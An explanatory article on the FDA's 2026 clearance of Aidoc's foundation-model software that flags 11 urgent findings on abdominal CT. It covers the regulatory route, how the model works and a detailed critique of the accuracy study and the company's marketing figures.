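# The FDA clearance of Aidoc's foundation-model triage software for abdominal CT

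## What the FDA cleared in January 2026

On 7 January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared software that searches CT scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis for 11 urgent conditions. Aidoc, a company based in Tel Aviv, makes the software. When the software detects one of the conditions, it sends a notification so that a radiologist can look at the scan sooner, but it does not make a diagnosis.

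In its clearance letter, the FDA (2026) lists the product as BriefCase-Triage: CARE Multi-triage CT Body (the multi-triage device), submission number K252970. CARE, short for Clinical AI Reasoning Engine, is Aidoc's foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many specific tasks.

Aidoc (2026) announced the clearance two weeks later, on 21 January, and cited 14 conditions. The extra three come from tools that the company already sold and now packages with the new 11.

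### CT scans and the emergency worklist

A CT (computed tomography) scanner sends X-rays through the body from many angles, and a computer turns the measurements into a stack of cross-sectional images called slices. A scan of the abdomen and pelvis can produce hundreds of slices. For many scans, staff first inject a contrast agent, a liquid that makes blood vessels and organs stand out. Emergency doctors often order abdominal CT because belly pain has dozens of causes, which they frequently cannot tell apart by physical examination.

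The finished scan goes to the hospital's image archive and joins the worklist, the queue of scans waiting for a radiologist. According to Aidoc, radiologists typically read emergency scans in order of arrival. If eight scans are ahead of a patient's and the only radiologist on duty takes ten minutes to read each one, the patient waits 80 minutes, even if the scan shows a dying bowel.

Hospitals can work around this by marking a scan as urgent, and a worried emergency doctor can phone the radiologist. Aidoc argues on its product page, *The First Comprehensive Foundation Model AI for Abdomen CT*, that the urgent label is no longer useful in emergency departments because almost every scan carries it. Aidoc is selling a product, though, and departments manage their queues differently. The argument is strongest for patients whose doctors do not yet suspect anything serious, because nobody will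 phone about them. Aidoc also includes outpatients, whose routine scans can sit in a long backlog even when they show an unexpected emergency.

### The 11 findings

A finding is a condition visible on a scan. Regulators call each finding that a device may flag an "indication", the term used in most of the press coverage. The clearance covers these 11 indications.

| Finding | What it is | Why delay matters |
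|---|---|---|
| Diverticulitis | Inflammation of small pouches in the wall of the colon | The colon can perforate, or an abscess can form |
| Abdominal-pelvic abscess | A walled-off pocket of pus | Infection can spread to the blood, and many abscesses need draining |
| Appendicitis | Inflammation of the appendix | The appendix can burst and spread infection through the abdomen |
| Intestinal ischemia and/or pneumatosis | Too little blood reaching the bowel; pneumatosis is gas in the bowel wall, sometimes a sign of dying tissue | Bowel can die within hours |
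| Obstructive renal stone | A stone that blocks the flow of urine from a kidney | Infection behind the stone can turn into sepsis, and a long blockage damages the kidney |
| Small bowel obstruction | A blockage of the small intestine, often from scar tissue after surgery | A trapped loop of bowel can lose its blood supply |
| Large bowel obstruction | A blockage of the colon, often from a tumour | The colon can swell until it tears |
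| Spleen injury | A tear or bruise, usually from a blow | The spleen bleeds heavily, sometimes days after the accident |
| Liver injury | A tear or bruise in the liver | Large vessels run through the liver, so blood loss can be fast |
| Kidney injury | A tear or bruise in the kidney (the loss of function that doctors call acute kidney injury is something else) | The kidney can bleed or leak urine |
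| Pelvic fracture | A break in the ring of bone at the hips | Broken bone can tear vessels and cause severe internal bleeding |

The conditions differ in urgency. Surgeons have only hours to treat intestinal ischemia, while many patients with mild diverticulitis go home the same day. The software flags each suspected condition in a separate notification, so the radiologist can at least tell which kind of emergency it may be.

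Acute pancreatitis and an inflamed gallbladder, both common causes of severe belly pain, are not among the 11 or the 14, although Aidoc calls the product comprehensive. The software does not flag a scan that shows only one of them.

### How 11 became 14

Aidoc's product page lists three more findings: aortic dissection (a tear in the inner wall of the body's main artery), intra-abdominal free gas (which has usually escaped through a hole in the stomach or bowel), and large aortic aneurysm (a ballooning of the main artery that can rupture). The aneurysm finding needs more explanation than the other two.

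In January a Medscape Medical News article, *AI Model FDA-Cleared to Triage 14 Conditions* (2026), listed the three older items as aortic dissection, free air and "abdominal aortic measurement". Its source for the new findings was Tom Valent, Aidoc's chief business officer, who probably supplied the list of older ones too. Aidoc's public registry entry *BriefCase-Quantification of Abdominal Aortic Measurement* describes a tool, released in May 2024, that finds the widest diameter of the abdominal aorta on contrast scans and prints it on a preview image. The tool gives a number for both normal and enlarged aortas and does not prioritise patients, so it belongs to a different device class from triage software, image management and processing software. Innolitics, which compiles FDA device records, lists an average error of about 1.5 millimetres over 162 test cases.

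The FDA cleared the flag for a large aneurysm later, in a letter dated 26 March 2026, together with flags for a collapsed lung, fluid around the heart, and a broken or dislocated shoulder. RegDataLab's *510(k) K253578*, an entry in a database of device clearances, lists the decision date as 26 February. The clearance came five or nine weeks after Aidoc's announcement, depending on which date is correct. Most likely, the 14-finding package of January consisted of 13 flags and a measuring tool, and Aidoc replaced the measuring tool with the aneurysm flag once the FDA had cleared it.

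The FDA did not clear all 14 findings in one decision. Hall (2026), in *FDA Clears CT-Based AI Triage Platform from Aidoc*, described a clearance for software with "a total of 14 cleared indications", which readers could easily take to mean a single review. The average accuracy figures of 97% and 98% in Aidoc's announcement cover only 11 of the 14 findings.

### What triage software may and may not do

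The FDA sorts devices into types and writes a rule for each. The multi-triage device comes under 21 CFR 892.2080, the regulation on radiological triage and notification software. The regulation, as published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, allows such software to analyse images and notify a designated list of clinicians that a time-sensitive scan is waiting. The software may not mark or highlight a location in the original image or remove a scan from the reading queue. Ordinary reading continues in parallel and remains the default for every scan. Under the definition in the FDA's *Product Classification* database, the software may not report any of its analysis beyond triage and notification.

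These restrictions come with a lighter burden of proof. Makers of software that marks suspicious spots for a radiologist (section 892.2070) or helps to characterise a disease (section 892.2090) have to show that radiologists read better with the software than without it. Makers of triage software have to show "effective triage" rather than better reading, and the regulation gives shorter time to review as an example. They also have to report a standalone study, which tests the software's output against expert labels with no clinician using the software.

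One argument for asking less of triage software is that a false flag takes a radiologist a few minutes, and a missed finding leaves the scan where it would have been in the queue without the software. This holds only as long as radiologists read unflagged scans as carefully as before. If they come to treat the lack of a flag as reassurance, a miss does harm that the regulation leaves out, because it is based on parallel reading.

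Fierce Healthcare's *FDA clears 11 new indications for Aidoc's triage solution* describes flagged scans as moving up in the queue. But according to the summary that Aidoc prepared and the FDA published with its letter, every scan keeps its first-in, first-out place. The flag appears in a separate desktop application and prompts the radiologist to open that scan next, so the result may be the same for the flagged patient. Aidoc adds that the device does not "deprioritize" any scan. That is true of the software, but a radiologist who opens a flagged scan early will get to the others later.

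Each flag comes with a preview, a compressed grayscale copy of one slice the software selects. The preview has no arrows or outlines, and its caption reads "Not for diagnostic use, for prioritization only". The ban on pointing to a location applies to the original image, so an unmarked copy is allowed, though seeing the slice still gives a radiologist a fair idea where to look.

Within this type of device, the FDA cleared one particular use:

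- The patient must be at least 18. This matters most for appendicitis, which is commonest in the teenage years.
- The scan may be a CT of the chest, abdomen or pelvis, with or without contrast.
- The users are hospital networks and medical specialists with appropriate training, and the device is for prescription use only.
- The output is a flag and a preview. Neither is a diagnosis, and the software leaves the original images unchanged.
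- Clinicians who receive a flag must still view the full images, and they must weigh the flag together with what else they know about the patient.

### Clearance by comparison

The FDA cleared this device rather than approving it, although Fierce Healthcare wrote "approved", as press reports often do. The FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* explains that premarket approval is the route for high-risk devices, and that the maker must demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently. Most devices of low to moderate risk take the 510(k) route, in which the maker must show that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, known as the predicate. A low- or moderate-risk device with no predicate goes through a third route, called De Novo.

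The predicate for the multi-triage device was another Aidoc product, a flag for aortic dissection that the FDA (2025) had cleared on 30 May 2025. It handles one condition, and only on scans with contrast. The new device handles 11 conditions, none of them dissection, and accepts scans without contrast too. Aidoc's argument for equivalence was that both products do the same job of notifying specialists, that every finding on either list is time-sensitive, and that Aidoc had adapted both from a foundation model that is locked, meaning that it does not change with use. (The summary's conclusion gives the purpose of both devices as flagging incidental pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, which neither of them does. It looks like text left over from an earlier submission.)

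This equivalence establishes the software's device type and level of risk, but not whether it can recognise a blocked colon, because the device it was compared with detects torn arteries. The evidence that it can detect each of the 11 findings comes from the standalone study, in which Aidoc tested them separately. The FDA made a similar point on 1 April 2026, when it refused Harrison.ai's petition to exempt several kinds of radiology AI, including triage software, from 510(k) review under certain conditions. According to Carey in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency held that much of the work behind one triage indication, such as the choice of test scans and the method for deciding the correct answer, may not carry over to another. The agency added that a company's past clearance does not prove it will develop its next device well.

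The FDA received Aidoc's submission on 17 September 2025, 16 weeks before the decision, according to the agency's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database. It had already granted the product a Breakthrough designation on 7 August, which Aidoc made public in September. The designation does not permit sales. To qualify, a device must provide for more effective treatment or diagnosis of a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition, and it must meet at least one of four further criteria, such as offering significant advantages over existing alternatives. The maker gets more contact with FDA experts during development and priority review. The designation can also make it easier to get extra payment from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65.

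Breakthrough designation does not change the standards for clearance. By 30 June 2026, according to the FDA's *Breakthrough Devices Program* page, the agency had granted 1,320 designations, and 210 devices had received marketing authorisation for the designated use, including Aidoc's multi-triage device. Designation does not guarantee authorisation, but the ratio is a poor guide to how often designated devices fail because many are still in development. Aidoc credits the designation with allowing the FDA to review more than ten findings in parallel within one submission, where the company had previously expanded one condition at a time.

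### The accuracy measures

Aidoc's standalone study used 280 scans for each finding. For appendicitis, for example, three senior radiologists, whose readings served as the correct answers, identified the condition in 141 scans and ruled it out in the other 139.

The software flagged 138 of the 141 scans that had the finding, a sensitivity of 97.9%. Of the 139 scans without the finding, it left 136 unflagged and wrongly flagged three, a specificity of 97.8%.

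Both figures depend on the operating point, which is the threshold score at which the software flags a scan for appendicitis. A lower threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms. Aidoc tested a default threshold and four alternatives for every finding. At the most sensitive setting for appendicitis, the software missed one case instead of three, but false flags rose from three to 16. At the most specific setting, it raised no false flags but missed five cases.

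The AUC, or area under the curve, summarizes performance across all possible thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen scan with the finding scores higher than a randomly chosen scan without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC for appendicitis was 0.995.

Prevalence is the share of scans that contain the finding. It was about half in this test, since Aidoc needed plenty of positive scans to measure sensitivity. It is far lower in a hospital, which reduces the share of flags that are correct, called the positive predictive value, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If 20 of 1,000 scans showed appendicitis, a figure chosen only for illustration, the software at its default setting would flag 19 or 20 of them, along with about 21 of the 980 scans without appendicitis. The positive predictive value would be a little under half, compared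 with 98% in the test.

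## How the software turns a scan into a flag

The software starts work once the scanner has finished, without waiting for a radiologist to ask for it. Suppose that a 70-year-old arrives at an emergency department at night with vomiting and a swollen belly, and that scar tissue has blocked the small intestine. The scanner saves the images in DICOM, the standard file format for medical images. Each file also holds metadata, such as the patient's age, the part of the body and the thickness of the slices. According to the FDA summary, the scan then goes through these steps:

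1. A routing program fetches the scan, and the software accepts the images only if their metadata match preset criteria.
2. The software removes the details that identify the patient.
3. It uploads the images to a Linux server in the cloud, meaning a remote data centre.
4. It analyses the series in chronological order. A series is one stack of slices, and an examination often has several, for example one from before the contrast injection and one from after it.
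5. For each of the 11 findings, it decides whether to raise a flag. In this patient the score for small bowel obstruction is above the threshold, so the software flags it. If the blocked bowel has also begun to die, the software can raise a second flag, for intestinal ischemia.
6. For each flag, it picks a key slice to represent the finding.
7. It sends the flag, with a preview of the key slice, to a desktop application on the radiologist's computer. In Aidoc's study the whole process took 45 seconds on average.

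The metadata check in the first step keeps out scans that the software cannot handle, such as a head scan or a child's. The FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020), which added this type of device to the regulations, lists the risk of inappropriate flags when such software analyses the wrong patients or images from an incompatible scanner. But when Blankemeier, Kumar and colleagues collected abdominal scans at Stanford to train a research model, they found that the metadata on contrast timing were often missing or wrong, and they had to work out the timing from the images (*Merlin*, 2024).

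If the check wrongly rejects the 70-year-old's scan, or if the upload fails, no flag arrives, just as if the software had found nothing.

### The preview image

The unmarked grey preview shows a caption and the date and time. The ban on pointing to a location covers only the original image. Read strictly, it would allow an arrow on the preview, but an arrow would arguably go beyond the triage and notification that the FDA's definition of the device type allows. The 2020 order also lists the risk that clinicians use the output to make a diagnosis. An arrow would make the preview more like detection software, for which the FDA requires more evidence.

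The preview is a poor basis for a diagnosis. A CT scan can hold up to 65,536 levels of grey, compared with 256 in an ordinary digital picture (Agrawal, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Pillar-0*). Radiologists switch between display settings to bring out bone, lung or soft tissue, and a compressed preview has lost much of the detail this requires. They also scroll through the slices. To confirm a blocked intestine, a radiologist follows the bowel until the swollen part meets the collapsed part. A single slice can show swollen loops but often misses the cause. For a pelvic fracture, one well-chosen slice may be nearly enough, so a busy radiologist may be more tempted to rely on the preview there.

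Aidoc has not explained how the software chooses the key slice. One published approach uses radiologists' reports, which often give the number of the slice that shows a problem. *Learning to Read Where to Look* (2026) describes a model that learned to locate findings by training on these slice numbers, without getting worse at classifying scans or matching them to reports.

### How a CT foundation model works

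Until recently, Aidoc built a separate algorithm for every condition. In Aidoc's *How the CARE™ Foundation Model Will Redefine Clinical AI*, Reut Yalon, the company's chief product officer, says each one took one to two years, from collecting scans to putting the product on sale. Training required pixel-level annotations.

With a foundation model, developers do most of the training once. During pretraining, a neural network learns general features from a large collection of scans that nobody has labelled for the purpose. Developers then fine-tune it on a smaller set of scans labelled for a particular finding. The review *Foundation Models in Radiology* (2024) set out to standardise the terminology, but Vergara-Richart, Rafael-Palou and colleagues (2026) found in *Vision Foundation Models in Radiology* that studies still differ in how they define "foundation model".

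Unlabelled scans are useful because hospitals already have a radiologist's report describing nearly every one, so a model can train on pairs of scans and reports without extra labelling. *Anatomy Contextualized Adaptation of CT Foundation Models* (2026) calls this the dominant approach for CT. *Jolia* (2026) presents a model trained on 74,434 such pairs, all from public collections.

The usual method, contrastive learning, needs two networks. The image encoder turns a scan into a list of numbers, often 512 of them, and the text encoder turns a report into a list of the same length. Training then works like a matching game. The networks receive a batch of scans together with their reports, and for each scan they have to pick out its own report. For scan *i* in a batch of *N*, the probability that the model gives to the right report is

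$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

Here *s<sub>ij</sub>* is the similarity between the numbers for scan *i* and those for report *j*, and τ controls how strongly the model favours the closest match. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the average penalty, −ln *p<sub>i</sub>*. With 18 pairs in a batch, random guessing gives a probability of 1/18 and a penalty of about 2.9, while a perfect match gives zero. To reduce the penalty, the image encoder has to detect whatever distinguishes one report from another, such as free fluid, a swollen bowel or a missing gallbladder.

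For a flagging task, developers keep the image encoder and add a small classifier, called a head, that turns the encoder's output into a score for the finding. *Astra* (2026) describes two ways to train it. Linear probing trains only the head and leaves the encoder unchanged, while full tuning trains both. Linear probing takes less computation and lets every finding use the same encoder. Full tuning can fit a particular finding more closely, but tuning separately for each finding produces several different encoders.

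### Merlin and Pillar-0

Two published research models show the method in detail. Neither is Aidoc's, and CARE may work differently.

Blankemeier and colleagues trained Merlin on 15,331 abdominal CT scans, the matching reports and 1.8 million diagnosis codes from the patients' records. They first posted the work in 2024 and, according to NIH's *Machine learning analysis of CT scans*, published it in *Nature* in March 2026. Training took about 160 hours on a single graphics processor. To make that possible, the team reduced each scan to 160 slices of 224 by 224 pixels, coarser than the original.

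A report on an abdominal scan covers about a dozen organs and regions, and a model can match it to the right scan by learning only its most striking phrases. Merlin's developers therefore split the reports into sections, such as liver or kidneys, and used a single section at every other training step. They tested how well Merlin recognised 30 findings without fine-tuning, using the F1 score, which combines the share of cases caught with the share of positive calls that are correct. Training without the split reports lowered the average score by 7.9 points out of 100.

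Next, the researchers fine-tuned Merlin to predict which patients would develop each of six chronic diseases within five years, with one output head per disease. It reached an average AUC of 0.708 using only 9 to 20 positive examples per disease. A network pretrained on everyday photographs needed about ten times as many labels to do as well. In outlining organs, Merlin beat nnU-Net, a program specialized for that task, when both had a tenth of the training scans, but nnU-Net did slightly better when both had all of them.

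Without fine-tuning, Merlin's average F1 score fell from 0.741 on Stanford scans to 0.647 on scans from another university hospital. On the second set, it did well on conspicuous findings such as an enlarged spleen but worse on subtle ones, including appendicitis and free air, which are both in Aidoc's 14-finding package. Fine-tuning can close such gaps, so these results are weak evidence about Aidoc's accuracy on those two findings. They do suggest that, after general pretraining, some findings need more further training than others.

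Pillar-0, from the University of California's Berkeley and San Francisco campuses, is larger. Agrawal and colleagues pretrained it on 155,292 examinations, of which 42,990 were CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. The model receives several versions of each scan, each with a display setting that radiologists use, such as those for lung, soft tissue and bone, rather than one version with the full range of densities compressed into a single grey scale.

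Pillar-0's developers tested it by freezing the encoder and training a simple classifier for each of 366 findings, using labels that a language model had extracted from reports. The average AUC for abdominal and pelvic scans was 0.864. Aidoc's study reported AUCs between 0.974 and 1.000 for its 11 findings, but the comparison is unfair to Pillar-0 because its average covers far more findings, its encoder was not fine-tuned, and its labels came from routine reports, which can omit findings.

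Pillar-0's most relevant result is in detecting bleeding in the brain, where it reached an AUC of 0.95 after fine-tuning on 2.5% of the training scans in a public collection. Three rival models needed between 50% and 100% of the scans to match that score, and two more never matched it. The test somewhat favoured Pillar-0 because its pretraining had included 14,348 head scans, whereas Merlin, one of the rivals, had trained only on abdominal scans.

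### What is public about CARE

Aidoc introduced the first version, CARE1, in December 2024. It said then that it had trained the model on millions of examinations, a fraction of the data it holds, and that the first product would be a retrained flag for rib fractures. Yalon later added that CARE uses self-supervised learning, which takes its training signal from the data instead of hand-made labels. She also said that Aidoc can build one generic model for each type of scan and region of the body and then adapt it to many conditions, which would make CARE a family of models.

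The training data are less clear. According to AuntMinnie's *Aidoc adds $150M to coffers*, the company said it had developed CARE on scans, electronic health records and lab reports. Yalon, however, says that models that take in records and lab results are still to come. Both statements can be true if Aidoc used records only during training, as the Stanford team did with diagnosis codes, and the finished software analyses images alone. The FDA summary mentions only CT images and their metadata as inputs to the multi-triage device.

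According to the summary, each training image had a tag for whether the finding was present. "Image" could mean a single slice or a whole scan. Tags on slices would show the software directly which slices contain an inflamed appendix, whereas with tags on whole scans it would have to infer this during training.

The summary uses "locked" to describe the foundation model in one passage and the finished algorithm in another. The word does not show whether Aidoc froze the encoder during fine-tuning. A locked algorithm does not change with use, so it cannot learn new errors in hospitals, but it also repeats existing ones until Aidoc releases a new version. Its accuracy can still fall if a hospital buys new scanners or changes how it gives contrast. Aidoc says that aiOS, the platform through which hospitals receive the software, continuously monitors for this kind of drift.

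Aidoc does not appear to have published a technical paper on CARE. Its current overview, *How Foundation Models Are Transforming Clinical AI*, says that the model learned from "real-world, multimodal data" and gives no specification. The company has not disclosed:

- the architecture (the type of neural network) or its size
- the number of scans in pretraining, or the hospitals, countries and scanners they came from
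- whether the model learned from radiologists' reports
- the number of labelled scans for each finding
- whether one network produces all 11 results or each finding has its own fine-tuned copy

The FDA probably knows much of this, because its 2020 order requires makers of triage software to describe their algorithms in detail, including every major component and any limitations. The labelling for customers must state which scanners are compatible and when the device may fail. Outside researchers have less information. They can see that 91% of the abdominal scans behind Pillar-0 came from one manufacturer's machines, and can test whether the model does worse on scans from others, but they can't look up the same figure for CARE. Academic models have gaps too. Vergara-Richart and colleagues, who work at the imaging company Quibim, reviewed peer-reviewed studies up to March 2026 and found incomplete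 reporting and too little testing geared to clinical use.

### One shared model or 11 separate ones

Sharing a foundation model should help most where labelled scans are scarce. A hospital network can gather plenty of examples of diverticulitis, but intestinal ischemia is much rarer, and an algorithm that has to learn abdominal anatomy from those few scans alone starts at a disadvantage. The results for Merlin and Pillar-0 support this reasoning, though they come from other tasks. The comparison with nnU-Net suggests that the benefit shrinks once labels are plentiful, so a separate algorithm might do just as well on appendicitis.

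The drawback is that one weakness can affect several findings at once. Agrawal and colleagues measured something close to this when they trained a version of Pillar-0 on images prepared with a single grey scale instead of several display settings. Its average AUC over 202 findings was 0.776, compared with 0.822 for the standard version.

Software can also perform worse on an unusual type of scan. *Assessment of commercially available artificial intelligence software for differentiating hemorrhage from contrast* tested an older Aidoc product, which flags bleeding in the brain and does not use CARE, on stroke patients who might still have had contrast agent in the brain. When contrast was present, the software flagged only 65.2% of the scans with a bleed. That product looks for one condition, so the problem affected only that condition. If a shared encoder had similar trouble with scans taken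 without contrast, the software might miss several conditions, including abscesses, dying bowel and torn organs. Scans without contrast made up only 0.26% of those that Blankemeier and colleagues selected for Merlin. The multi-triage device accepts such scans, but Aidoc has not said how many it used in training.

Shared errors matter especially for a patient with two findings, like the 70-year-old if the blocked bowel has begun to die, because either flag could prompt an early reading. In Aidoc's study, the software missed 4.5% of small bowel obstructions and 3.4% of cases of intestinal ischemia. If those errors were independent, it would miss both conditions in about 0.15% of patients who had both (0.045 × 0.034). If every missed ischemia came with a missed obstruction, it would miss both in 3.4% of these patients, about 22 times as many. The true figure could be anywhere in that range,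 since Aidoc tested each finding separately and the FDA summary does not report how often misses coincided.

Eleven separate algorithms on the same platform would not be fully independent either, because they would share a routing program, upload and server. A wrong body-part label could keep a scan from reaching any of them. A fault in a shared model may also be easier to notice than a fault in a single-condition algorithm. If flags for six conditions become rarer in the same week, somebody will probably ask why, but a drop in flags for spleen injury alone could be mistaken for chance.

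An updated encoder could raise accuracy for every finding that uses it, but it could also reduce it for some, so Aidoc would have to test all 11 again. Depending on the change, Aidoc might also need a new 510(k) clearance.

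## The accuracy study submitted to the FDA

Aidoc's direct evidence that the multi-triage device can detect its 11 findings comes from one standalone study. The company ran the software on 1,769 CT scans from six US clinical sites and compared its flags with the readings of three senior board-certified radiologists. Nobody used the flags to treat patients or choose which scan to read next.

### How Aidoc built the test

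The study was retrospective, using scans that the sites had already taken for ordinary care. The FDA summary also describes it as blinded but gives no details. In studies like this, blinding usually means that the radiologists who decide the correct answers don't see the software's output.

Aidoc tested each of the 11 findings on a set of 280 scans, about half of them positive for that finding. The sets total 3,080 scans, but only 1,769 are distinct because Aidoc used many scans in more than one set. For example, a scan that shows appendicitis can also serve as a negative in the test for spleen injury. Reuse does not distort the result for any single finding, but it means the 11 results are not independent. If the reused negatives happened to be easy to classify, specificity would be too high for several findings at once.

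Some of the negative scans showed inflammation, cancer, heart or vascular disease, injuries or chronic disease. This makes the specificity figures more credible, because it is harder to tell a blocked bowel from an inflamed one than from a normal one. The summary does not state how many scans showed each condition.

The scans came from machines by four manufacturers. GE machines produced 33% to 40% of the scans in each set, and Canon, Philips and Siemens machines produced 17% to 26% each. Patients were 18 to 90 years old, and slices were 0.5 to 5 millimetres thick. Aidoc excluded scans with an inadequate field of view, such as those that cut off part of the region of interest.

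To keep the test fair, Aidoc used scans that were "distinct in time or center" from those in its training data. The same hospital could therefore have supplied training scans from one year and test scans from another. The software would then have learned from that hospital's scanners and its way of giving contrast, and it might do worse at a hospital whose scans were not in the training data. The summary does not give the number of test sites that also supplied training scans.

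The study is fairly large by the standards of the field. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices cleared up to 2023. The median sample size was 300 and the median number of sites was four, each among the devices that reported it. But each of Aidoc's findings was tested on only 280 scans, close to the median for a device's entire study.

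### The goals

Aidoc's main goal, set in advance, was an AUC above 0.95 for every finding. Its secondary goals were 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity.

The figure of 0.95 probably comes from the FDA's classification. The agency files the multi-triage device under two product codes, QAS and QFM. The QFM entry states that such a device establishes effective triage through high sensitivity and specificity, with an AUC above 95%, but the QAS entry has no such number.

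This helps explain how Aidoc could meet the requirement to show "effective triage" without measuring how soon radiologists opened the flagged scans. Under the QFM definition, a high AUC can take the place of a shorter time to review. AUC is a sensible measure here because it measures how well the software separates urgent scans from the rest. However, radiologists see only whether a scan is flagged, not its score, so their experience depends on sensitivity and specificity at the threshold in use.

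The summary is also unclear about whether the AUC itself or the lower end of its confidence interval had to exceed 0.95. The FDA summary for Aidoc's later device, which flags four findings including large aortic aneurysm, specifies the lower end. The multi-triage device would meet either requirement, but for small bowel obstruction the lower end is only 0.002 above the threshold.

### Results for each finding

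The figures below are for the default setting, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Each interval is roughly the range of true values compatible with the result, given the number of scans.

| Finding | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverticulitis | 0.999 (0.997–1.000) | 98.6% (95.1–99.8) | 98.5% (94.7–99.8) |
| Abdominal-pelvic abscess | 0.992 (0.985–0.997) | 95.0% (89.9–98.0) | 95.7% (91.0–98.4) |
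| Appendicitis | 0.995 (0.986–1.000) | 97.9% (93.9–99.6) | 97.8% (93.8–99.6) |
| Intestinal ischemia and/or pneumatosis | 0.988 (0.975–0.997) | 96.6% (92.2–98.9) | 96.3% (91.5–98.8) |
| Obstructive renal stone | 0.986 (0.973–0.995) | 94.0% (88.9–97.2) | 96.9% (92.3–99.2) |
| Small bowel obstruction | 0.974 (0.952–0.991) | 95.5% (90.9–98.2) | 96.0% (91.0–98.7) |
| Large bowel obstruction | 0.996 (0.991–1.000) | 97.9% (94.1–99.6) | 99.3% (95.9–100) |
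| Spleen injury | 1.000 (0.999–1.000) | 99.3% (96.1–100) | 98.6% (94.9–99.8) |
| Liver injury | 0.999 (0.997–1.000) | 98.6% (94.9–99.8) | 98.6% (94.9–99.8) |
| Kidney injury | 0.998 (0.995–1.000) | 98.6% (94.9–99.8) | 99.3% (96.1–100) |
| Pelvic fracture | 0.989 (0.976–0.998) | 96.5% (92.0–98.9) | 96.4% (91.7–98.8) |

Every finding met the goals, with sensitivity and specificity well above them. Across the 11 sets, the percentages correspond to 46 misses among 1,584 positive results and 36 false flags among 1,496 negative ones.

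The software did best on spleen injuries, missing one of 140 and raising two false alarms. Its results for liver and kidney injuries were nearly as good. The summary does not give the severity of the injuries. A deep tear surrounded by blood is much easier to see than a shallow one, so the software would do better on a set with many severe injuries than on a set of minor ones.

Sensitivity was lowest for obstructive renal stone, at 94%. The software missed nine of 150 cases, and the confidence interval extends to a miss rate of about one in nine. Small stones may be part of the difficulty, because 65% of the scans in this set had slices between 2.5 and 5 millimetres thick, and a small stone may appear on only one or two slices. The software also has to distinguish a stone that is blocking the flow of urine from one lying harmlessly in the kidney, which does not count.

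Small bowel obstruction had the lowest AUC, 0.974, although its sensitivity was slightly better than that for stones. The two measures differ because AUC also takes into account how low the missed scans scored. The test had 154 scans with an obstruction and 126 without, so there are 19,404 ways to pair one of each. An AUC of 0.974 means that the software gave the scan without an obstruction the higher score in about 505 of those pairs.

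Most of these errors must involve the seven obstructions that the software missed. At the most specific setting, 135 of the obstructed scans scored higher than every unobstructed one, so they account for none of the errors. The default setting caught 12 more. Each of those could rank below at most the five scans that the software wrongly flagged, which makes no more than 60 errors. That leaves about 445 for the seven missed scans, or 64 each. On average, then, a missed obstruction scored lower than about half of the scans with no obstruction at all. (This assumes that Aidoc calculated the AUC directly from the scores rather than from a smoothed curve.)

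A slightly lower threshold would not have caught most of the seven missed obstructions. The same calculation gives a better result for renal stones, with a missed stone ranking below only about a fifth to a quarter of the negative scans. The summary does not describe the missed scans, so it is unclear whether the seven obstructions were early or partial, or had something else in common.

Rankings in the middle of the table mean little. Pelvic fracture and intestinal ischemia, for example, had five misses each. The averages weight every finding equally, but hospitals see many more kidney stones and small bowel obstructions than spleen injuries. Even if the software matched every rate in the table at a hospital, it could therefore catch slightly less than 97% of the positive cases there.

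### The five settings and the "up to" figures

The summary labels Aidoc's four additional operating points AOP1 to AOP4, from the most sensitive to the most specific. Aidoc describes AOP1 as the point with the highest sensitivity at which specificity is still acceptable, and AOP4 as the point with the highest specificity at which sensitivity is still acceptable. A value is acceptable if the lower end of its confidence interval is at least 80%. For abscess, AOP1 is close to that limit, with a specificity of 87.2% and a lower bound of 80.6%.

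The table below averages the published results over the 11 findings and converts the percentages back into numbers of scans.

| Setting | Average sensitivity | Average specificity | Misses (of 1,584) | False flags (of 1,496) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOP1, most sensitive | 98.5% | 92.8% | 25 | 108 |
| AOP2 | 97.1% | 96.7% | 47 | 50 |
| Default | 97.1% | 97.6% | 46 | 36 |
| AOP3 | 95.1% | 98.5% | 79 | 23 |
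| AOP4, most specific | 92.1% | 99.7% | 126 | 5 |

These averages explain the two "up to" figures in Aidoc's January announcement, which gave an average sensitivity of 97%, followed by "up to 98.5%", and an average specificity of 98%, followed by "up to 99.7%". The product page gives the same numbers. Most readers would take "up to" to mean the best result among the 11 findings. CTech's *FDA clears Aidoc's foundation-model AI for broad clinical triage* reported the specificity that way, with some indications reaching 99.7%.

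The "up to" figures of 98.5% sensitivity and 99.7% specificity are averages over all 11 findings, taken at opposite settings. No finding had a specificity of 99.7% at any setting, and 98.5% was not the highest sensitivity, since spleen injury reached 99.3% at the default. When Aidoc (2025) announced the submission two months earlier, it gave the figures as "up to 98.5% at maximum sensitivity" and "up to 99.7% at maximum specificity", with a footnote explaining that they were means. The January announcement and the product page leave out the settings.

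The main figures of 97% sensitivity and 98% specificity both describe the default setting. If a hospital chooses the most sensitive setting for every finding, average specificity falls to about 93%, which tripled the false flags in the test. If it chooses the most specific setting, average sensitivity falls to about 92%, which raised the number of misses from 46 to 126.

The effect of changing the setting varies widely by finding. For abscess, AOP1 cuts misses from seven to one but raises false flags from six to 18, which some hospitals might accept. For intestinal ischemia, where a miss may do the most harm, AOP1 catches only one more case out of 146 and adds three false flags.

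Some of the settings make little sense on these numbers:

- For small bowel obstruction, sensitivity is lower at the "highest sensitivity" setting (94.8%) than at the default (95.5%). Lowering a threshold can only add flags, so either AOP1 uses a higher threshold than the default for this finding or the table contains an error. The difference is one patient.
- For large bowel obstruction, AOP4 misses 12 cases instead of three and avoids no false flags. One negative scan evidently scored so high that even the strictest threshold let it through.
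- For spleen, liver and kidney injuries, specificity already reaches 100% at AOP3. AOP4 only adds misses. It might still avoid some false flags in a hospital with thousands of negative scans, but a test with 140 cannot show this.

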